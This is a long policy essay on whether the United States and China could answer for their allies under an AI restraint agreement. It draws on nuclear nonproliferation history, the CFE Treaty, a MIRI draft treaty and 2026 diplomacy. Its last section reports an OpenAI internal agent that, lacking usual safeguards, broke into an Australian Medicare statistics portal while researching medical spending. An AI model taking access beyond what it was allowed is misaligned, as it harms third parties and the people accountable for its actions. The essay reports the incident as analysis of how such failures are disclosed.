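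The researchers compared the model's predictions with declassified American documents on 13 cases, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately.

| What American officials expected | Cases | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The country would not stop, and others might follow | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid what they knew |
| The country would not stop, but others were unlikely to follow | Argentina, Brazil | Shared or published it |
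| The country would probably stop | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 | Shared or published it |

All 13 cases fit, but the researchers had to infer what officials expected from documents those officials sometimes wrote while arguing for a policy. In several cases, "sharing" meant private talks or leaks. Friendship alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Washington kept quiet about India and Iraq, which were not its allies, and exposed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it.

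Shielding of this kind would be worse for a bloc agreement than hiding half of all breaches at random, which the earlier arithmetic assumed. A leader that behaved as Washington did would report the breaches it could correct and hide the ones that were hardest to correct. Beijing would receive many honest reports of small breaches, which might persuade it that Washington would report large ones too.

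In the model, secrecy can also damage the agreement over time. If other countries know that the enforcer sometimes hides breaches, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may start to arm even when nobody has cheated. A monitor run by many states would find it harder to keep breaches secret, but it would also expose some that nobody could reverse, and other countries might then breach the agreement too.

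### Did fear of allies bring the superpowers together?

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who also contributed to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that trouble with France and China led the superpowers to cooperate. He gives more weight to strategic parity, reached when the Soviet Union could strike the United States as heavily as the United States could strike it.

While the United States was fairly safe from Soviet attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that started over Berlin might destroy those cities, and every additional government with a say over nuclear weapons increased the danger. The crises over Berlin and Cuba convinced both sides that they had to stabilise their relations. Nuti sees the treaty as partly a result of this change, and adds that Moscow always worried mainly about Germany, not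 China.

Both explanations could be partly right. Parity explains well why Washington gave up nuclear sharing when it did, but not why it pressed South Korea and Taiwan so hard in the 1970s, when neither was likely to start a nuclear war in Europe. Fear of losing control over allies explains those cases better, but it explains less about Pakistan, where both superpowers' policies followed their interests in Afghanistan.

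If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing might start policing their allies' AI development after seeing how hard it is to lead an ally that has its own dangerous technology. If Nuti is right, they would do so only once each felt very vulnerable to the other, and a country that believed it was safely ahead might prefer to strengthen its allies.

### Whether allies still accept the bargain

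Rewarding allies for restraint gives them a reason to hint that they might abandon it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how Japan and North Korea, for different purposes, both used their ability to produce plutonium to press the United States to change its policy. A country using this leverage has to threaten enough to be taken seriously, but not so much that nobody believes it would keep a promise to stop. On this account, the best time to bargain is when the country first becomes able to make material for a bomb.

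The benefits a superpower offers in return for nuclear restraint can also lose their value. Verdier writes that North Korea, Iraq and Iran accelerated their nuclear programmes when Soviet assurances became less credible in the late 1980s and Russia withdrew them in 1991. Bell (2023) and his co-authors argue that American leverage has been declining too, and that Washington will have to "pay more" for the non-proliferation deals it can still get. In April 2023, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and in return the United States gave it a larger part in planning for nuclear war.

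The doubts have grown since 2025. According to an essay from the American think tank CFR, the second Trump administration treats allies less as friends than as burdens and has given little thought to how they will adjust. In November 2025, the White House announced its support for a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, although half a century earlier it had threatened Seoul to stop a reprocessing plant.

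Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) examine what would happen if Japan sought the bomb, and reject the view, now held by some Americans, that nuclear-armed allies would relieve the United States of part of its burden. They accept that American guarantees are under growing strain, but argue that helping allies get a bomb quickly could increase America's burdens, and that China has ways to attack or coerce Japan before it has one. An ally that left the bargain to build its own weapon would be most vulnerable just before it had one.

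Cooperation between the superpowers is also weaker. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia that could lead to unchecked proliferation. She believes cooperation still serves all three. Even so, a superpower has less reason to restrain its allies if it doubts that its rivals will restrain theirs.

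Guarantees may not have been the strongest tool. In *Atomic assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) finds that alliances are better at preventing a nuclear programme from starting than at ending one, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States does more to end it. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, since both relied on American reactor fuel. An American-led AI bloc could use access to chips and cloud computing in a similar way, but American chipmakers need equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, so the United States would also depend on its allies. Washington could instead offer protection in return for restraint on AI, but some allies already consider its guarantee too weak to justify forgoing nuclear weapons.

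## Arms limits set bloc by bloc in the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty

The superpowers kept much of their understanding about nuclear-capable allies private, but they wrote the two blocs into the treaty that limited tanks and aircraft in Europe. On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact so that neither could mass forces for a surprise attack. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved by the end of 1991, before the treaty entered into force.

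### Equal ceilings for two groups

The treaty's text, available from the Federation of American Scientists, divides the parties into two groups by the alliance they had joined. The western group had 16 members, and the eastern group had six: the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. The limits applied to five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so tanks in Texas or Siberia did not count. The table also gives each superpower's share within its own group.

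| | Limit per group | Limit per state | Soviet share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 | 4,006 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,372 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 | 2,492 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 784 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 518 |

The limit per state was meant to keep any country from holding more than about a third of the arms allowed to both groups combined. Only the Soviet Union came close to it. The United States had a fifth of its group's tank allowance, slightly less than Germany's share.

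The United States and the Soviet Union, as leaders of the two blocs, settled the limit on any one state's aircraft between themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of an American inspection agency's history, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed on 5,150 aircraft, the least the Soviet military would accept. They then presented the number to their allies, and the negotiators fixed the group ceiling afterwards.

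A group could still have gathered its whole allowance near the border between the alliances, so the treaty also set limits for nested zones. In the innermost zone, which ran from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary, each group could keep up to 7,500 tanks in active units. The limit was 10,300 for the next zone, which added France, Britain, Italy, Denmark and the westernmost Soviet military districts. A separate flank zone covered the northern and southern edges of Europe, including Norway, Turkey, Bulgaria and the Soviet districts around Leningrad and the Caucasus. Each group could keep up to 4,700 active tanks there, a limit that, according to NTI, was meant to make an encircling attack harder.

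### How each group shared out its total

The two groups divided their ceilings differently. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, report that the Warsaw Pact's six foreign ministers agreed on a legally binding division two weeks before the signing. Of the 20,000 tanks allowed to each group, the Soviet Union took 13,150 of the Pact's, and the other five countries shared the remaining 6,850. NATO had only an agreement in principle, and its members' shares came to 19,142 tanks, 858 below the ceiling.

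Pooling the limits allowed some members to add equipment while others cut theirs. Germany, which had absorbed East Germany's forces, had to give up more than half of its treaty-limited equipment. Portugal could more than double its tanks, from 146 to 300. A state could also raise its limit later by giving 90 days' notice, but if the increase would take the group over a ceiling, another member had to lower its limit by the same amount.

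Each state told all the others its own maximum, and the treaty made that state alone responsible for not exceeding it. Members of a group only had to consult each other to keep their combined maximums within the group's ceiling. If Poland had kept 200 tanks too many, NATO's complaint would have been against Poland, and the Soviet Union would not have been responsible. The treaty therefore limited each bloc's total but held each state responsible for itself, as an agreement without blocs would. National maximums made it possible to identify which member had exceeded its share, which a pooled total alone would not show.

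### Who could inspect whom

Every state reported its weapons to all the others when it signed the treaty and then each year. Inspectors checked the reports by visiting a sample of "objects of verification", mostly regiments, airfields and storage sites. The *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists) required each state to accept visits to 20% of its objects in the first 120 days and 10% in each of the next three years, while it was destroying equipment. The rate then returned to 20% for another 120 days, and was 15% a year after that.

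If inspectors visited 15% of objects each year, chose them at random and always recognised a violation, they would have a 15% chance that year of finding a violation confined to a single regiment. If the violation involved ten regiments, the chance would be about 80%. States could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse.

Any state could inspect any other, including its own allies. This rule could be abused, because an ally's inspection counted toward the inspected state's quota. A country with 100 objects had to accept 15 inspections a year, and three allies making five visits each could have used them all. The treaty forbade states to inspect their allies in order to evade verification, and the protocol allowed no more than five inspections a year of another member of the same group. Otherwise, each group decided how to divide its inspections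 among its members.

The treaty area included no American territory, so inspectors could examine only the US forces stationed in Europe. An AI agreement could hardly exempt a leading country's home territory in this way, since most of its data centres would be there.

Disputes went to the Joint Consultative Group, which had a representative from every party. Any state could put any question about the treaty on the group's agenda, and a single objection could block a decision. The group could not impose penalties. A dissatisfied state could withdraw from the treaty with 150 days' notice if it decided its supreme interests were in danger.

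States carried out the cuts and inspections on a large scale. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that they cut more than 52,000 weapons from 1992 to 2008, most of which they had to destroy or convert to civilian use. It reports about 6,000 inspections over the same period, though it also gives a looser figure of "more than 4,000".

### Two alarms about Soviet weapons

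The first two alarms both concerned the Soviet Union and came from the first exchange of data, on the day the treaty was signed. Nobody vouched for the Soviet Union, which matches the assumption in the earlier calculation that nobody would vouch for a bloc leader accused of cheating.

Western governments suspected a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 weapons in the Soviet figures. Most of it arose because the Soviet Union had been moving equipment east of the Urals before the treaty applied. The number of Soviet tanks in the treaty area had fallen from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694. Moving the equipment exempted it from the treaty's cuts but broke no rule.

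According to *Over my dead body!*, another chapter of the agency's history from the Federation of American Scientists, Shevardnadze had set out the figures and transfers in a letter to Baker in October 1990, so Washington already had the explanation when it raised the alarm. In January 1991, about two months after the signing, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 weapons, and the issue faded.

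The other alarm took much longer to settle because the two sides disagreed about what the treaty covered, though they agreed on many of the facts. The Soviet military had reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and claimed that the treaty did not cover naval forces. An official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, says that the Soviet Union had left out more than 6,000 weapons in these and other organisations. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's own allies, rejected the Soviet interpretation.

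The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada raised the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, which met almost continuously that winter. In early December, American negotiators also flew to Moscow. When Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov refused to count the weapons, the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body!"

The parties had 90 days from signature to correct their data. On 14 February 1991, the Soviet Union submitted revised figures that still left out almost 5,500 weapons. That day, Baker announced that President George H. W. Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate for approval. In March, Moscow offered to count half of the disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*, but Washington wanted all of them counted.

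The breakthrough came in late May, when the Soviet chief of staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, visited Washington. President Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered him not to return without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, although Yazov still opposed one. The foreign ministers announced a compromise on 1 June. On 14 June, nearly seven months after the alarm, a conference of all 22 states accepted it in Vienna.

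The Soviet Union could keep the weapons in its coastal and naval units but had to cut the same number elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It had to make half of the tank cuts inside the treaty area. When American lawyers pointed out that this meant 466.5 tanks, the Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467. The limits also excluded 1,701 armoured personnel carriers belonging to the forces that guarded nuclear missiles.

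Moscow made these promises "outside the framework of the treaty", so neither government had to admit that it had misread the text. South Africa's denial may similarly have made it easier for the country to give up its nuclear test. The settlement also closed the loophole for the future by counting equipment on land regardless of which organisation held it, unless the documents specifically exempted it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or a government could move a data centre from a company to its navy and claim that the limits no longer applied.

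In a separate statement, the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals by 1995. The pledge was only politically binding, and other states would check compliance by satellite. In 1996, after the deadline had passed, Russia was again promising to honour it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

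The complaint began in a forum of 22 states, but the American and Soviet leaders settled it. They did not always keep their allies informed, and Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany objected that Washington and Moscow were settling a multilateral treaty between themselves. But a smaller forum may have been necessary. Govan (2022), a retired American brigadier general, argues in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that any future consultative body should delegate work to a smaller group of states, because a large standing body is too inflexible. He also recommends doing this work quietly, away from political reactions to apparent bad faith.

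The main pressure during the dispute was the threat that the treaty would never take effect. This threat worked because Gorbachev wanted both the treaty and a summit with Bush that the dispute was holding up. The seven-month delay did limited harm because states had not yet begun the required cuts.

### How the treaty outlived the eastern bloc

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty entered into force, leaving its weapons spread across the new states. According to figures from February 1991 published by the Federation of American Scientists, 67% of the tanks and 70% of the armoured vehicles in the Soviet republics were outside Russia. The successor states had to decide which of them would inherit the right to own these weapons.

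Eight states divided the Soviet limits among themselves in an agreement signed in Tashkent on 15 May 1992, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania chose not to join the treaty, but Russian forces still based there remained open to inspection. The treaty took effect that July and formally entered into force on 9 November, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Major Instruments of European Conventional Arms Control*.

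The fixed total probably made the division easier, because the successor states only had to agree on shares that added up to the old Soviet limit and did not have to renegotiate the balance with NATO. Individual responsibility also helped, because each new state could take over its own limits, reports and inspections without a leader to supervise it.

The zones caused more trouble. Their designers had expected the main danger to come from the centre of Europe, but Russia now saw more need for troops in the south, where it was fighting in Chechnya. Russia also considered it unfair that only it and Ukraine had special limits on where they could keep weapons on their own territory. At the November 1995 deadline for the cuts, Russia had more weapons in the flank zone than the treaty allowed.

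In mid-1996 the parties agreed to apply the original flank limits to a smaller part of Russia and set higher limits for the whole of the old flank area. Russia's overall limits did not change. American and Russian delegations did most of the negotiating, although the countries most worried about the result included Turkey and Norway. The agreement took effect in May 1997 and gave Russia two more years to comply, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. Russia later exceeded even the higher flank limits but stayed within its overall limits.

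In 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that abolished the group ceilings. Each country would have a national ceiling for its own weapons and a territorial ceiling for all ground weapons on its soil, including those of foreign forces. Foreign forces would need the host's consent.

The adapted treaty never took effect, because all 30 parties had to ratify it and the NATO members refused. They wanted Russia to meet its new weapons limits first and to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had pledged when it signed. In 2002, NATO accepted that Russia had met the weapons limits but still insisted on the withdrawals. Russia objected that the withdrawals were separate political commitments. It was also unhappy that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without any arms limits, since the original treaty had no provision for new members.

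On 12 December 2007, Russia suspended its participation, citing the delay. The treaty allowed withdrawal but made no provision for suspension. Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspections, and said that the limits no longer bound it but that it had no plans for a build-up.

NATO members kept carrying out the treaty for almost four more years. In November 2011, the United States stopped accepting Russian inspections and sending Russia its data, and it expected most of its allies to do the same, but it continued to meet its obligations to every other party. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Azerbaijan continued to allow inspections despite their close ties to Russia. So one state's breach did not release everybody else, contrary to the simple two-bloc model.

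Russia announced its withdrawal on 10 May 2023, more than a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and left on 7 November. The United States and its NATO allies responded the same day, announcing that they would suspend their participation from 7 December. The suspension gave them more freedom to move forces to countries near Ukraine, such as Romania and Bulgaria, and let them stop sharing information with states close to Russia.

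### Whether the bloc design was to blame

Govan argues that when an arms treaty balances two sides, any state that changes sides upsets the balance, and the disadvantaged side will almost inevitably say the treaty no longer serves its interests. He sees this in the history of both the original Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty and its adaptation.

The numbers support him. In 1990, the two groups had the same five ceilings, which added up to 78,800 weapons per group. By January 2007, six countries from the old eastern group had joined NATO and brought their limits with them. NATO's members in the treaty then had a combined limit of 101,697, which was 3.6 times Russia's limit of 28,216. The original text still put Poland in Russia's group, so by its wording Polish inspectors could visit Russian units only five times a year.

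The drafters foresaw that a state might change sides, but they provided only for a conference, which would open within 15 days of a request and normally last no more than three weeks. The treaty did not specify whether a departing state should take its share of the ceiling with it.

The treaty outlasted the Warsaw Pact by many years, and most of the cuts and inspections took place after the Pact had disappeared. Russia participated fully until 2007, even as NATO expanded. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, dates the real break to 2015, when Vladimir Putin abandoned the treaty, and writes of the "amazing persistence" that Soviet and Russian leaders had shown towards it until then.

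The disputes that blocked the treaty's revision also had more to do with wars and troops abroad than with group ceilings. Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, calls it a "document of peace" whose rules could not cope with violent conflict, since states can't make the required cuts during a war. The war in Chechnya led to disputes over the flank limits, and disagreement over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova held up ratification. Govan himself partly attributes the treaty's collapse to complications from its limits on where states could put weapons within their own borders, which a treaty without blocs could also have included.

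The adapted treaty's failure is the strongest evidence that wider conflict, rather than the bloc design, was to blame. It had removed the bloc ceilings, and Russia had ratified it, but it failed because of a dispute over Russian troops in two countries outside both alliances. The bloc design probably did not end the original treaty, but it made the deadlock more damaging. The original treaty stayed in force during the dispute, and each enlargement of NATO made its terms look worse to Russia, which gave Russia a growing reason to stop waiting for the adapted version.

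The treaty's long life is also weaker evidence for its design than it seems, because few members wanted all the weapons they were allowed. Many states cut more than the treaty required, by nearly 18,000 weapons in total. In 2007, the enlarged NATO's members in the treaty held 61,281 weapons, which was 60% of their limit and less than the original ceiling for 16 countries. Limits are easy to keep when governments are shrinking their armies anyway, but governments are likely to want more computing power each year. The members of an AI bloc would therefore probably use all of their shares and argue over any that became free.

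An AI agreement would therefore need to settle in advance what happens when a member changes sides. Suppose two blocs each have a ceiling of 100 units of computing power, and a country with a share of 10 moves from one to the other. If it takes its share along, the ceilings become 90 and 110, which is roughly how NATO's advantage grew. If both ceilings stay at 100, the bloc it left can expand by 10, and the bloc it joined has to cut its other members' shares to make room. The second rule preserves the balance, but it gives the receiving bloc's members a reason to turn the newcomer away.

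## Could the United States and China answer for other states on AI?

The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty limited each alliance's total weapons but made every state responsible for its own. The fullest draft of an AI restraint agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes a similar approach. Written by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, it puts the United States and China in charge of a single group of states but leaves each state responsible for what happens on its own territory.

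### An agreement run by two governments

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would keep the halt in place for decades if necessary, but acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept it.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, check what data centres do with them and decide which research to restrict. The Council could take new decisions only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the technical body. In an emergency, the body's head could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the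 Council approved it. Other members of the agreement could join the Council's debates by invitation.

The rules on training depend on how much computation a run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
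| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because better algorithms will make models more capable with the same computation. The technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

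Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. The technical body would also monitor chip factories so that every new chip was tracked when it left the factory.

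Members could usually sell AI chips to each other, but they would need the Council's consent to sell the machines that make chips. The sale of a Dutch machine to a Japanese factory would therefore require approval from both China and the United States. The Dutch government has objected strongly to the United States deciding on ASML's sales, and it would be unlikely to welcome China doing so too.

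Countries outside the agreement normally could not get AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centres. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the work. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does under the NPT through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

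### Which of a leader's jobs the draft assigns

The United States and China would set the rules together, since no change could last without the agreement of both. They would also share the monitoring, and each would monitor everyone, not just its own allies. For example, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to sign before a Dutch laboratory began a medium-sized training run. The two countries would supply auditors for high-risk organisations and interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics. Each would also continue gathering its own intelligence, and the technical body would tell both what it knew about declared runs.

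The state where a breach happened would be mainly responsible for correcting it. Every member would need a domestic agency able to penalise researchers, and would have to halt and report any forbidden run it discovered. The technical body could order a pause in a run it had approved, and chips might have a mechanism that let the Council switch them off if it could not verify compliance. Members would also commit to a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary "protective actions" against one another.

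The draft's articles on governance, training, chips and research do not make the United States answerable to China for what the Netherlands does, or China answerable to the United States for what Pakistan does. The draft is therefore closer to an agreement among individual states, with two supervisors, than to an agreement between blocs.

This would help with false alarms. If a Dutch data centre's power use resembled that of a prohibited training run and only Washington, as bloc leader, investigated, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe its findings. Under the draft, Chinese inspectors could examine the data centre and its records themselves. Washington would find it much harder to shield an ally, and Beijing could more easily accept an honest explanation.

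In return, allies would have to let Chinese inspectors into their laboratories. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, and it allows more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Those sites would include military and intelligence data centres, which are also the most likely to arouse suspicion. With less access there, inspectors would have more trouble showing that an alarm was false.

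The consensus rule is a bigger weakness. The Council approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites that a member suspects, and its proactive decisions need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Either government could therefore apparently block an inspection of itself or an ally. The two would supervise all other states closely, but no third party would rule on disputes between them.

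### Other designs

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

That estimate complicates Plan A, the proposed American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's analysis of the plan includes only two players. If the third country were still a couple of years behind in 2035, it could reach the paused frontier less than halfway through the pause. The two governments would then have to restrain other states even if they had signed only with each other.

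Finke's imagined agreement between China and the 32 NATO members would include many more countries as equals. But China would face an entire rival alliance, and the agreement would leave out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which matter more to the AI chip supply than most NATO members do.

Middle powers, meaning states with smaller AI industries than the two leaders but some leverage over them, could also try to lead. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make many of the machines and much of the specialised memory that advanced AI chips require. Together they could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States or China, a sanction on the leaders that the MIRI draft lacks. But the threat would work slowly because existing chips and factories would keep running for years. China and the United States could also pressure each of these states separately, as the Nexperia affair and the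 MATCH Act show. Middle powers might have more success providing inspectors acceptable to both leaders than commanding either of them.

### The groupings of 2026

Neither country leads a bloc that has agreed to limit AI. The nearest American equivalent is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, 24 countries had signed its declaration, which does not appear to bind them as a treaty would. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union among the group's members.

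On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands did not sign. The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, so each keeps its own rules. They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, security and AI adoption. None covers restraining AI development, and the declaration's stated aim is growth.

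China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, as Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation's aims are cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. These aims are broad enough to include limits on training one day, but they don't give Beijing authority over other members' laboratories.

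Some countries don't fall clearly into one camp. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica but also sent its AI minister to sign the Shanghai agreement, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Indonesia helped found the Chinese-led body and has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it seems to have separate arrangements with American organisations. If a data centre in Kazakhstan caused alarm, it would be unclear whether the United States or China should investigate.

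Membership is also a poor guide to how much influence Washington or Beijing has over a country. India signed the San Francisco Declaration without being an American treaty ally, and Brazil's signature in Shanghai doesn't mean that it would close a laboratory because China asked. The Cold War bloc leaders could threaten to withdraw troops, reactor fuel or security guarantees, but neither Washington nor Beijing can make an equivalent threat to many of these countries.

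### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before their presidents met in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then agreed on a communication channel and on the dialogue due by November, which was to cover AI's risks and benefits, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

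The United States and China were still building their AI warning channel in November. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the channel was meant to let either country promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could reduce false alarms, because the two sides would be more likely to agree on which results are worrying. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether the United States would pass on a warning about an incident in an allied country.

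Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included their understanding about human involvement in military decisions. In the broader Chinese account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

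It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. The accounts of Shenzhen describe an understanding between the two presidents, not one of the dialogue's sessions. Neither the understanding nor the channel limits training or includes inspections. The two governments had barely started to answer to each other for their own AI, let alone for other states' AI.

The two countries also continued to compete. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A president with that view is unlikely to enforce a global limit on American allies.

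### Where AI alarms would come from

The earlier example gave all twenty states the same 1% risk of a false alarm. That probably overstates the benefit of the bloc design, because it attributes 90% of the alarms to the allies. Scher and colleagues say that most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China. Companies there would run more of the large and unusual workloads that cause false alarms, and each government would watch the other most closely. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

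Suppose instead that each leader has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm per period, each of the 18 allies has a 0.2% chance, and any unresolved alarm ends the agreement. The risk of a mistaken breakdown is then 1 − 0.95² × 0.998¹⁸, or about 13%. If the leaders clear every alarm about their allies, only false alarms about the leaders themselves can end the agreement by mistake, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

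| Who clears alarms | Risk of a mistaken breakdown per period | Chance of lasting ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.9% | 25% |
| Leaders clear 80% of their allies' alarms | 10.4% | 33% |
| Leaders clear all of their allies' alarms | 9.8% | 36% |
| A joint commission clears a quarter of all alarms | 9.8% | 36% |
| A joint commission clears 80% of all alarms | 2.7% | 76% |

A commission that settles only one alarm in four does as well as two perfect bloc leaders. At these rates, choosing between blocs and a flat agreement makes little difference. Most of the danger comes from the two countries that nobody vouches for.

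The rates are guesses, and higher rates for the allies would change the result. The allies would cause half of all alarms if each one's rate rose from 0.2% to about 0.56%. If each ally's rate were 1% and the leaders' stayed at 5%, the risk would be about 25% with no alarms cleared and 10% with all the allied ones cleared, so bloc leaders would be very useful.

Allied rates could rise that far if computing power spread faster than the companies that use it. Chinese customers already rent computing power in other countries. Suppose a Chinese company rented American chips in the United Arab Emirates and the building's power meter showed a suspicious rhythm. Beijing might say the alarm was Washington's responsibility because the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Washington would point out that the customer was Chinese. An agreement between blocs would need a rule for such cases,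 based on where the chips are, who owns them or who is using them.

The size of a cluster also affects how often states suspect one another. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Even an ally with modest resources and no frontier laboratory could therefore attract suspicion that nobody can easily confirm or dispel.

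### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 shows how news of an AI failure travelled between a US company and the government of Australia, a close US ally. In June, OpenAI told an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

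The table follows a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that an Australian minister released in November.

| Date | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Its own review of past agent runs |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | An OpenAI email, sent the day before to an inbox for tips from the public |
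| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | Services Australia |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers | Services Australia |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office | The minister's team |

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. That 93-day delay was more than half of the 5.7 months that a late cheat would need in Gan's example.

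The email was a real warning that looked like a possible false alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes. Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and only then took the portal offline. It rated the impact as low. Four days later, its chief information security officer had still not involved Australia's AI Safety Institute because he had been focusing on the technical response.

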